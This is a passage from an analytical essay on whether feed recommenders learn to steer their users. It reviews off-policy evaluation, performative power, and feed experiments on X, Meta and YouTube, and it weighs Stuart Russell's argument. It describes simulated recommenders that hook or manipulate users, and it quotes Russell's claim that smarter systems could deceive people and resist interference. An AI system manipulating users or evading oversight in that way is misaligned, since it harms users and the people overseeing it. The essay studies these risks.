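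| Doubly robust | 0.618 | 0.631 | 2% |

All three methods put the long-horizon recommender ahead, but their estimates of its lead differ by a factor of fifty. Importance weighting also gives values more than twice what the old recommender earned. The team attributes these high values to the cap they put on large weights and to errors in estimating the old recommender's probabilities. The errors are the more likely cause, because rewards here are never negative, so a cap can only lower the estimate.

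*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines historical data with a short experiment to avoid the months of waiting a long-term live test requires. The usual shortcut assumes that short-term outcomes capture everything about an algorithm's long-term effect, which is false for clickbait because it increases clicks now and damages engagement later. On data from live tests at a music streaming service, the new method was more accurate than the existing feasible methods.

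None of these estimates shows how a policy gets its reward. A policy that makes people listen compulsively can have the same estimated value as one that finds them better music.

### Tests that favour short-sighted recommenders

Academic researchers mostly use a simpler test, next-item prediction. They hide the next item a person chose and check whether the recommender ranks it near the top. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) surveyed papers on reinforcement learning for recommendation at major conferences from 2017 to 2022. Of the 24 that tested item recommenders on recorded data, 22 used next-item prediction.

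The survey argues that scoring a recommender one prediction at a time can't show what reinforcement learning is supposed to add, because this test ignores how a recommendation changes what the user does later. The test also favours recommenders that copy the old one, because users could only choose from what the old one showed them.

In the example of casual and hooked users, suppose the log comes from the bandit that kept showing casual users useful items for ever. A copy of that bandit gets a perfect score. The Q-learner with γ = 0.9 puts the teaser first, so its top item never matches the log, even though it would get far more engagement. Someone reading the scores would conclude that the Q-learner was a poor recommender and never find out that it hooks people.

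A recommender can also score well on a test that misses its failures. If it picks the item with the highest of thousands of estimated values, it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, and reinforcement learning can spread that error from one state to the next. Next-item prediction only measures where the recommender ranks the logged item, so it can miss a poor first choice.

In later work, Matveev and colleagues used next-item tests only as a check. Of the three recommenders compared, their long-horizon one was the worst at finding the tracks people had liked or finished, but it had the highest estimated long-term reward.

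### Performative power

All the methods so far study the recommender. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, instead ask how much a platform could change its users by changing its algorithm. Their definition is

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the set of users, and z(u) is a measurable quantity for user u, such as minutes of political video watched per day. The symbol f is a change to the algorithm, z_f(u) is what that quantity would have been under the change, and dist is the distance between z(u) and z_f(u). The formula averages this distance over all users and takes the largest average that any available f could produce ("sup" is in effect the maximum).

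Suppose a platform has three users and two possible changes. One would alter their daily minutes by 10, 0 and 2, and the other by 3 each. Increases and decreases count equally. The averages are 4 and 3, and the performative power is the larger average, 4. The users can also be creators, in which case z describes the videos they make.

Performative power is a property of the platform and doesn't measure what its ranker has learned. Suppose all users are casual and z records whether each one is hooked. Showing them teasers would hook them all, so the platform's performative power is 1, the maximum, whether it currently runs the bandit, which never shows casual users a teaser, or the planner, which always does.

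Performative power, or how much a platform can change its users, limits what a far-sighted ranker could gain by steering them. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its predictions to existing data with one that also considers how its predictions will change people. They prove that the second firm's advantage is small when performative power is low. In their theoretical model, personalisation increases performative power and competition reduces it, to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

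Experiments can't easily establish that performative power is low. Ruling out steering would require an upper bound on that power, but testing one change to an algorithm gives only a lower bound, since some untested change might have a larger effect.

### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a lower bound for online search, without help from Google or Microsoft. They wrote a browser extension, Powermeter, that hides the results page as it loads, rearranges it at random, and then displays it, all in about 40 milliseconds. The extension never adds anything to the page, and it stores the arrangement each person got for each query, so reloading doesn't change it.

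From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google. These were the effects on clicks:

| Change on Google | Effect on the result that moves down |
|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | Clicked on 24% of the time instead of 43%, a loss of 44% |
| First result moves to third place | Loses 27 percentage points, more than half its clicks |
| Second result moves to third place | Loses 39% of its clicks |
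| First result moves to second, below added ads and shopping boxes | Loses 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. It resembles the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival shopping services down the page and put its own in a prominent box.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there, so Google's order also mattered. But moving a result by one place redirected almost a fifth of all clicks, and participants in a trial run apparently didn't notice the move.

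The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages might differ for the public, but the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place move in Britain. A more important limit is that, to analyse each search separately, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next. That assumption is reasonable for search, but it excludes lasting changes in users, which are the ones that matter for foresight.

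*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how a similar extension can capture a feed, reorder or edit the posts, and insert questions for the user without the platform's cooperation. Researchers can follow the same people for weeks and measure whether they change. Such experiments show how a different order affects people, but not whether the platform's own ranker has learned to exploit that effect.

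### A direct test for foresight

A far-sighted recommender that steers its users should give up some engagement at first, gain more later, and leave its users different. A platform could test for all three by changing only the discount factor:

1. Train several copies of one recommender, identical except for γ.
2. Assign people to the copies at random and keep each person with the same copy for weeks or months. Let each copy retrain on data from its own group, since it may take more than one round to find a strategy.
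3. Compare engagement on the first visits and on later ones.
4. Finally, show everyone the same posts, chosen without regard to anyone's history, and compare again.

These are the results for casual users under the original rewards, if each copy learns the best policy for its γ and the common post in step 4 is a teaser:

| γ | Visit 1 | Each of visits 2–10 | Visit 11, same teaser for all |
|---|---|---|---|
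| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Hooking users becomes worthwhile at the break between 0.2 and 0.6. Everyone sees the same thing on visit 11, so any difference on that visit must come from the users.

Step 4 is needed because a recommender can also give up engagement early to find out what someone likes. Its later gains then come from knowing the user better, and they disappear when everybody gets the same posts. If a high-γ copy does worse throughout, it has probably just learned badly from a noisier signal.

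A null result would be harder to interpret. With the catchy teaser, every copy shows teasers from the first visit, so all the groups look alike even though everyone gets hooked. The test detects only foresight, and would need another group shown randomly picked posts to detect influence. The copy with γ = 0 may also be an unreliable baseline if years of A/B tests have already tuned its value model towards whatever brings people back.

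Researchers have already run parts of this test. Krueger and colleagues used unit tests to check for the same sacrifice in toy environments. YouTube's SlateQ trial compared a myopic ranker with a long-horizon one on real users. Google's study of search ads ended by giving every group the same ads. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a long-horizon policy with a greedy one in simulated sessions, and the long-horizon policy got 9.1% more long views and 4.8% more saves. It measured engagement but did not establish whether the simulated users had changed.

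Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems*, came closest to the first step. They built simulators from four public sets of film ratings and trained recommenders with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. Reward fell as γ rose. To see whether planning could help, they also searched for good sequences of 40 films, keeping the ten most promising sequences at each step. Picking the best film each time achieved over 99.5% of this search's reward on three datasets and 98.4% on the fourth.

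Foresight may still be useful despite these results. A film rating records an immediate reaction, so a simulator built from ratings contains hardly any lasting effects for a planner to exploit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the datasets are unsuitable for testing long-term recommenders. Poor learning can also hide the benefits of foresight. In *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021), full reinforcement learning did worse than a version with a shortened horizon, which the paper attributes to large errors in estimating long-run values.

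Most simulators also treat the supply of posts as fixed, so they leave out creators who adapt to the ranker (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*).

### Who has the data

The test needs a log of what each person saw, in order, with the probability of each recommendation and what the person did afterwards. It also needs enough random recommendations to learn from, random assignment that lasts for months, and permission to change the live ranker. Only the platforms have all of this. An outsider could train small rankers at different values of γ and use them to reorder people's feeds through a browser extension. But Powermeter had 85 participants, far too few to detect small changes in how often people return.

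Outsiders have also lost some access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended academic researchers' free access to its data interface in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. "Very large" means more than 45 million users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The list includes services run by Meta, X, Google and TikTok, and the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS discussed Article 40 at a conference in September, and Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarised her view of it as helpful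 "but not a perfect solution".

Neither the DSA nor the rules that implement Article 40 define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by narrowing the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregation removes the individual sequences that a study of foresight needs. Daily totals could show that teasers and engagement rose together, but not that the people who got teasers were the ones who came back.

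Article 40 also gives researchers access to data, but no right to make a platform train and launch four versions of its ranker. They may do better to ask for records of experiments that platforms have already run. Any company that replaced a myopic ranker with a long-horizon one has probably compared the two on randomly assigned users, as YouTube did. Those records would show whether engagement dipped before it rose. If the company later moved both groups to the same ranker, they would also show whether the difference between the groups lasted.

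## What experiments on real feeds have measured

Outsiders can change what a feed shows and measure the effects on its readers, though they can't retrain the platform's ranker with a different discount factor. Several teams have run such experiments since 2020, on Facebook, Instagram, X and an imitation of YouTube. Together they have measured three kinds of outcome: what people see and do, how they feel, and what they believe or want. A change to the feed can have a large effect on one of these and none on another.

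### What people see and do

In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run an experiment without X's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

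Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and about 20% more from entertainment accounts. It also contained 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts.

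Switching participants from X's chronological feed to its ranked one also raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average user to about the 56th percentile. Switching participants the other way lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned some of the more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less.

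In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The 50% is the company's own figure, and it is a maximum rather than an average. Mosseri gave it while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

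Mosseri said this happened because companies, brands and publishers fill up a chronological feed. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If so, part of the 50% arose because years of ranking had increased the supply of professional posts, and a platform that had always been chronological might not suffer the same loss.

A chronological feed may not always reduce engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed, treating users as followers of an account if they had retweeted it the month before. Engagement rose in about a third of the months. Because this result comes from a model, I would give it much less weight than the live experiments.

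For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos, which gave them more control over the recommendations. They ran four experiments on a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, each with about 2,500 Americans, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then picked the next one from four recommendations. They watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes. Some people got a balanced mix, with two recommendations on each side of the issue. Others got a slanted mix, in which three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched.

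Under the slanted mix, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced mix, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Someone choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points. The shift is that small because the slant follows the latest video rather than the first. A random chooser would match the side of the first video 75% of the time on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, which averages about 62%, against 50% for the balanced mix. Over four choices, 12 points is about half a video, a small enough difference in viewing to be a reason not to expect much change in anyone's opinions.

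### How they feel

Experimenters often measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing political party. A common method is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

The strongest evidence that a feed's content affects these feelings comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts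 people saw before the intervention were hostile by this standard.

The team ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, inserted extra ones. After three days without any changes, the intervention lasted for seven. Short surveys inside the feed asked people how they felt at that moment, and a longer survey followed the day after the experiment ended. The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these differences from the control groups:

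| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The table gives all feelings on scales from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison covers only the size of the change, since nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the day after. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

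Both effects on warmth the day after were only just statistically significant, but opposite interventions moved people in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation for both. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. This may be noise, since the confidence intervals are wide, or a few very hostile posts may cause most of the harm.

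People shown fewer hostile posts in the first experiment may also have used X slightly less. The first version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog, the published results show that these people spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. An engagement-based ranker might therefore keep hostile posts in the feed, though perhaps more because they are political than because they are hostile, since they got no more engagement than other political posts.

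In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranker selected for each user with those a chronological feed would have shown, and asked the users about them. The ranker amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

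In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in either direction had no detectable effect on affective polarisation (hostility between the parties) or life satisfaction. The amount of hostile content removed probably explains much of the difference from Piccardi and colleagues' result. They removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, while a chronological feed still contains whatever hostile posts a user's chosen accounts write.

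A platform may do better with a different ranker than with none. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers. Four were designed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news. The team registered ten outcomes in advance, including mental health, empathy between groups and support for partisan violence. The main result is that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement.

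### What they believe

For a few years, the evidence suggested that changing people's feeds did not change their political beliefs. Guess and colleagues found that three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect on people's political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) summarises two related experiments from 2020, also on Meta's platforms. One showed people less from sources that shared their politics and the other showed them fewer reshared posts, but neither reduced polarisation.

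Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later criticised the comparison in the chronological-feed experiment. Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranker around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group therefore used an unusually cautious version of the ranked feed for at least part of the study. This mainly undermines conclusions about misinformation, but it also means the experiment didn't test Facebook's usual ranker.

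Gauthier and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiment had used a ranked feed before it began. If the ranker had already changed them, and the change lasted, turning it off for three months would not reveal that change. Testing for this requires people who haven't been using the ranked feed. In the X experiment, 24% of participants were on the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows the effect of switching the ranker on for this group and, in the last column, the effect of switching it off for everyone else.

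| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
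| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching the ranker on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Switching it off moved them 0.02, also in a conservative direction. A small sample can't explain the weaker result, because the group that could switch the ranker off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on. Party identification didn't change in either group.

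The last row suggests the likely mechanism. People on the ranked feed saw posts by conservative activists and followed some of them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so those activists' posts keep appearing after ranking is turned off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched.

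The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive, because people had chosen their own original feeds. The chronological group was older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but people who left the default feed may also differ in ways no survey recorded. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

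Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the same explanation, since leaving removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranker. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In a similar experiment in 2020, deactivation lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

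The YouTube-style experiments found very little change in beliefs. Liu and colleagues scored people's views on an issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most differences between the slanted and balanced mixes were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted mix moved conservatives 0.03 points in the conservative direction and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points.

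The experiments could detect persuasion. When Liu and colleagues compared moderates who started with a liberal video to those who started with a conservative one, they estimated effects two or three times as large as the smallest they could reliably detect. So the videos themselves could change minds, even though tilting the recommendations by half a video mostly didn't.

Their fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that YouTube leads people to more and more extreme videos. Participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Again, there was no detectable polarising effect. The team also found that YouTube's real recommendations didn't become more extreme from one video to the next, and were slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

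### What they say they want

What people say they want differs from what a ranker infers from their engagement. Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranker had picked for them. When the team ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead, the feeds contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but may have been more of an echo chamber because people tended to want posts from their own side.

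Ziv Epstein and colleagues compared X users' feeds with their values in a study of ragebait that drew a response from Nikita Bier in August 2026. They observed the ranking without changing it, as Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, though some coverage could give the impression that they changed it. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and had them fill in a questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism. A browser extension collected the users' For You and Following feeds, and the team scored the posts against the same values.

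Posts from the accounts users followed reflected the users' values, but the more a post conflicted with those values, the more likely the ranker was to amplify it. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) attributes this to users being more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That explanation is too broad, as Epstein told Gault that the meaningful mismatch was in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions.

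A few replies can still have a large influence if the value model weights them heavily. Suppose 6.8% of interactions were replies and the rest were likes. At X's August 2026 weights of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, replies would contribute 6.8 × 5 = 34 points and likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so replies would supply 42% of the total. This is a rough illustration, because the study predates those weights and the weights multiply predictions rather than counts of actual interactions.

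Epstein and colleagues also found that Democrats got more ragebait than Republicans, but they don't know why. Democrats may argue with opponents more often, or X may have more right-wing posts to argue with. Changing the reply weight for a random group of users could help separate these explanations, but only X could run that experiment on the live ranker.

Neither study measured whether anyone's values or wants changed. The closest result to a preference shift in any of these experiments was on X, where people chose to follow accounts they wouldn't otherwise have followed and kept following them.

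### Would a far-sighted ranker change the results?

For most of these experiments, it wouldn't matter whether the ranker looks ahead. Liu and colleagues set the mix of recommendations themselves, so no ranker's objective affected the difference between what their two groups saw. Piccardi and colleagues started from X's feed, where a far-sighted ranker might have put more or fewer hostile posts, but reading one presumably has the same effect on someone whatever the ranker's objective. The same goes for posts shown by the alternative rankers in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

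A heavy weight on predicted replies can produce the results on ragebait on its own, even if the ranker doesn't plan ahead. A ranker that does plan ahead might favour the same posts if arguing brings people back, or avoid them if arguing wears people out.

A myopic ranker can cause lasting changes like those on X, although changes that outlive the ranking look more like the work of a ranker with a long horizon. For example, a user reacts to an activist's post and follows the activist, and the follow stays in place without any planning by the ranker. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people before and after the seven weeks, so their data would not show the early dip in engagement that can reveal a ranker with a long horizon.

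Instagram's figure could also come from either kind of ranker. In the example of casual and hooked users, suppose that a chronological feed shows only useful items. A planner with enough foresight has hooked everyone and gets 0.8 per visit. On the first visit after the switch to that feed, engagement falls to 0.4, a drop of 50%. With the catchy teaser, a bandit also hooks everyone, and the drop is the same. Later visits would give more evidence about whether the users had changed, but not about the ranker's foresight. In the example, engagement recovers to 0.5 on the second visit because the users are no longer hooked. If Instagram's users had not changed, there would be no such recovery.

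Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared a platform's own ranker with a chronological feed. The size of the effects in such experiments could depend on the ranker's foresight, since a ranker that had learned to change its users might shift their attitudes more. But there are no measurements of a myopic version to compare them with. Platforms have compared myopic and foresighted rankers, for example in YouTube's SlateQ trial, and have published the effects on engagement and retention, but not on people's feelings or beliefs.

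### What short experiments on individuals miss

People use feeds for much longer than seven days or seven weeks. Suppose each week with fewer hostile posts adds 2.1 degrees of warmth towards the other party, and some of the accumulated gain fades every week. If half of it fades each week, the total levels off at 4.2 degrees. If 5% fades, it levels off at 42, which would transform American politics. A one-week experiment would measure the same 2.1 degrees in both cases. The true effect could also shrink as people get used to the new feed.

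Longer experiments would help, but most people would still enter them after years of using a ranked feed. If everyone on a platform has used one, researchers can't form a control group that has never been exposed. X was unusual because a quarter of the active users in the sample were on the chronological feed. Researchers might learn more from new accounts, or from a country where a platform has just introduced ranking.

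All these experiments also treated only individual participants and left the rest of the network unchanged. If Piccardi and colleagues had removed hostile posts from everyone's feed, participants' friends would have been calmer too, and might have written calmer posts. The measured effect excludes such changes and any response from creators, so it could be much smaller than the effect of changing the feed for everyone. It could also be larger than that effect, if hostile authors found new wordings that the language model didn't catch.

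Effects on a few vulnerable people are hard to detect in averages. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect average changes as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on their 0-to-1 scale. If one viewer in a hundred moved halfway across the scale and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005. Detecting that would take at least sixteen times as many people. Researchers could look for the affected group directly, but only if they knew beforehand who was likely to be in it.

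The samples may not include the people most at risk. Participants had to agree to take part, and those in Piccardi and colleagues' study had to use X in a desktop browser. Liu and colleagues also avoided white nationalism, pro-ISIS videos and vaccine scepticism, because experimenting with them would have raised serious ethical problems. Critics of YouTube worry most about subjects like these, and opinions about the minimum wage are a poor guide to how someone might join an extremist movement.

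## What the capability gap implies for the scale of harm

Changing people's feeds for a few weeks has had real but mostly modest effects on what they feel and believe. Writers disagree widely about the total harm. Russell argues that feed algorithms have already done enormous damage without being very intelligent, and that more intelligent ones would do worse. Someone could argue instead that systems this limited can't do much harm. A third view is that the harm comes from reach and business incentives, so we can learn little about general agents from feeds.

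### Russell's argument

Russell made the argument in a single paragraph of *Human Compatible* (2019), most of which appears in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. It has five steps:

1. Feed algorithms aim to maximise clicks.
2. Predictable users bring in more clicks, and people with extreme political views are more predictable.
3. The algorithms have learned to change users' preferences to make them more predictable.
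4. Great harm has followed.
5. A really intelligent algorithm would do worse.

The claim about the aim is roughly right, although today's value models count many actions besides clicks.

The claim about predictability needs qualifying, because someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. The platform earns more by predicting users whose interests are concentrated. Suppose one user has a 4% chance of clicking on any post about politics, sport or cooking, while another has a 10% chance with politics and 1% with the other two. Both click on 4% of randomly chosen posts. A ranker that can predict these rates gets clicks on 4% of posts from the first user and, by showing only politics, 10% from the second.

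So a ranker could gain by concentrating people's interests without making their views extreme. A passion for cooking would benefit it as much as a passion for extreme politics. Russell finds it hard to imagine what die-hard centrists would reliably click on, but a centrist who loves football could reliably click on football. In Sparr's simulation, a long-horizon recommender rewarded for any click left fewer users with extreme views than there were at the start.

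Real users were also still not very predictable in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by Arvind Narayanan, people engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Narayanan's explanation is that people "are just not that predictable".

The argument depends most on its third step, that the algorithms have learned to change people. In July 2023, Russell based this step on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and the link to polarisation on common sense (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). He added that the platforms' secrecy made large-scale tests impossible. Russell had worked on one such simulation, a study of induced preference shifts with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. A news item from CITRIS, a University of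 California research institute, reported that the study had found that certain recommenders "try to manipulate user preferences", but those recommenders served only simulated users.

### Noise and better matching

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would learn to change people, but doubts that today's systems do. He argues that changing people is hard, so noise and the gain from showing people what they already like would swamp any gain from it. He also distinguishes changing what someone wants from telling them about something new. A recommender that introduces a viewer to a YouTube channel may get years of extra clicks without changing the viewer's tastes.

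A ranker can often match posts to a user's current interests and change the user at the same time, which weakens the point about better matching. If twenty posts have almost the same chance of a click, a long-horizon ranker can choose the one that raises later engagement most, while losing almost no clicks today. Small lasting changes also add up. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, over 300 posts, an effect of 0.25% would be enough for the recommender to gain engagement by polarising a strongly left-wing user.

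Noise is the more serious obstacle, because detecting an effect that small takes millions of users. A platform could pool data from similar posts, but a myopic ranker's objective doesn't reward detecting the effect.

One reader commenting on *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* asked whether training would still produce a ranker that favours extreme political posts if those posts did not make people more predictable. The reader guessed that it would, because such posts also get immediate clicks. If so, feeds could be pushing people towards extremes even if Russell is wrong about why. Franklin (2022) argues that showing people a narrow selection makes them more predictable, which benefits the owners, and that this often happens without anyone intending it.

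### How much harm has followed

Russell's list of consequences includes the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. Shah criticised this kind of evidence more broadly in the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. The essay linked to four sources on the harm done by recommenders. Two were news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. One was about what users believed Facebook's algorithm did. The last was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders for that rather than, say, email. He was not convinced either way about whether there was a major problem. Vendrov came to agree that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative" and added a note to the essay saying so.

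The evidence has improved since 2021, but it does not support Russell's list. The strongest results, on partisan hostility and on political views among X users, are shifts of a few points on a scale. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for the first three ideas mixed. Stray works at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded.

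Nobody has shown a deployed feed ranker learning to change its users in order to get more clicks, which is a weakness in Russell's argument. But this is partly because only the platforms could run the test, so the lack of evidence counts less against him than it otherwise would.

### Would a more intelligent system do worse?

Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, calls recommenders "very simple algorithms" and says that a more intelligent system pursuing a badly chosen objective could act in advance to stop people interfering, acquire more resources, and deceive people about its intentions. This last step of the argument doesn't depend on what feeds have done so far.

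"More intelligent" can mean several things, though, as Russell himself points out in *If We Succeed* (2022). A system can have an excellent memory and be unable to plan, like a search engine, or the reverse, like a chess program. A ranker that only got better at predicting clicks would be more capable but still wouldn't look ahead. In the example of casual and hooked users, whether foresight led the system to hook people or free them depended on its rewards. So the prediction holds when a system keeps a harmful objective and gains foresight or new ways to act, but not for every improvement.

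Russell proposes instead a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. He acknowledges that such a machine might also gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, so maximising clicks is not the only objective that could create this incentive.

### Weak systems and small harms

The opposite argument is that feeds do little harm, because feed rankers can't plan and a system that can't plan can't do much harm. Shah doesn't argue this, but a reader could easily infer it from his position.

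The claim that feed rankers can't plan fairly describes X's published formula, though some platforms train recommenders on later rewards. But a ranker that can't plan can still do a lot of harm. Drift can change people's tastes without any foresight in the ranker, A/B tests can select whichever version hooks the most users, and some harms don't require the user to change at all.

Narayanan gives the example of adverts showing earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates are so low that the advertising system counts such an advert as a success if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity. The system does not record that the other 999 were disgusted.

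Facebook's feed is a larger case. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" to favour friends and family over brands. Its formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. By 2019 Facebook had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and divisive posts reliably attract them. Narayanan thinks the 2020 change may have backfired too, though the leaked documents don't show whether it did.

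Recommender systems can also waste people's time without foresight. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) notes that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that use these systems. It traces this regret to the platforms' assumption that what people do reveals what they want. A platform that sincerely tried to please its users could make the same mistake.

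So a system's weak capabilities don't imply that it does little harm. The harm could still be small, but showing that would require measuring it.

### What a billion users do to a small effect

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a billion people each lose one minute a day that they would rather have spent on something else. Hardly anyone would notice, but a billion minutes is about 1,900 years, so over a year the loss comes to almost 700,000 years of human time.

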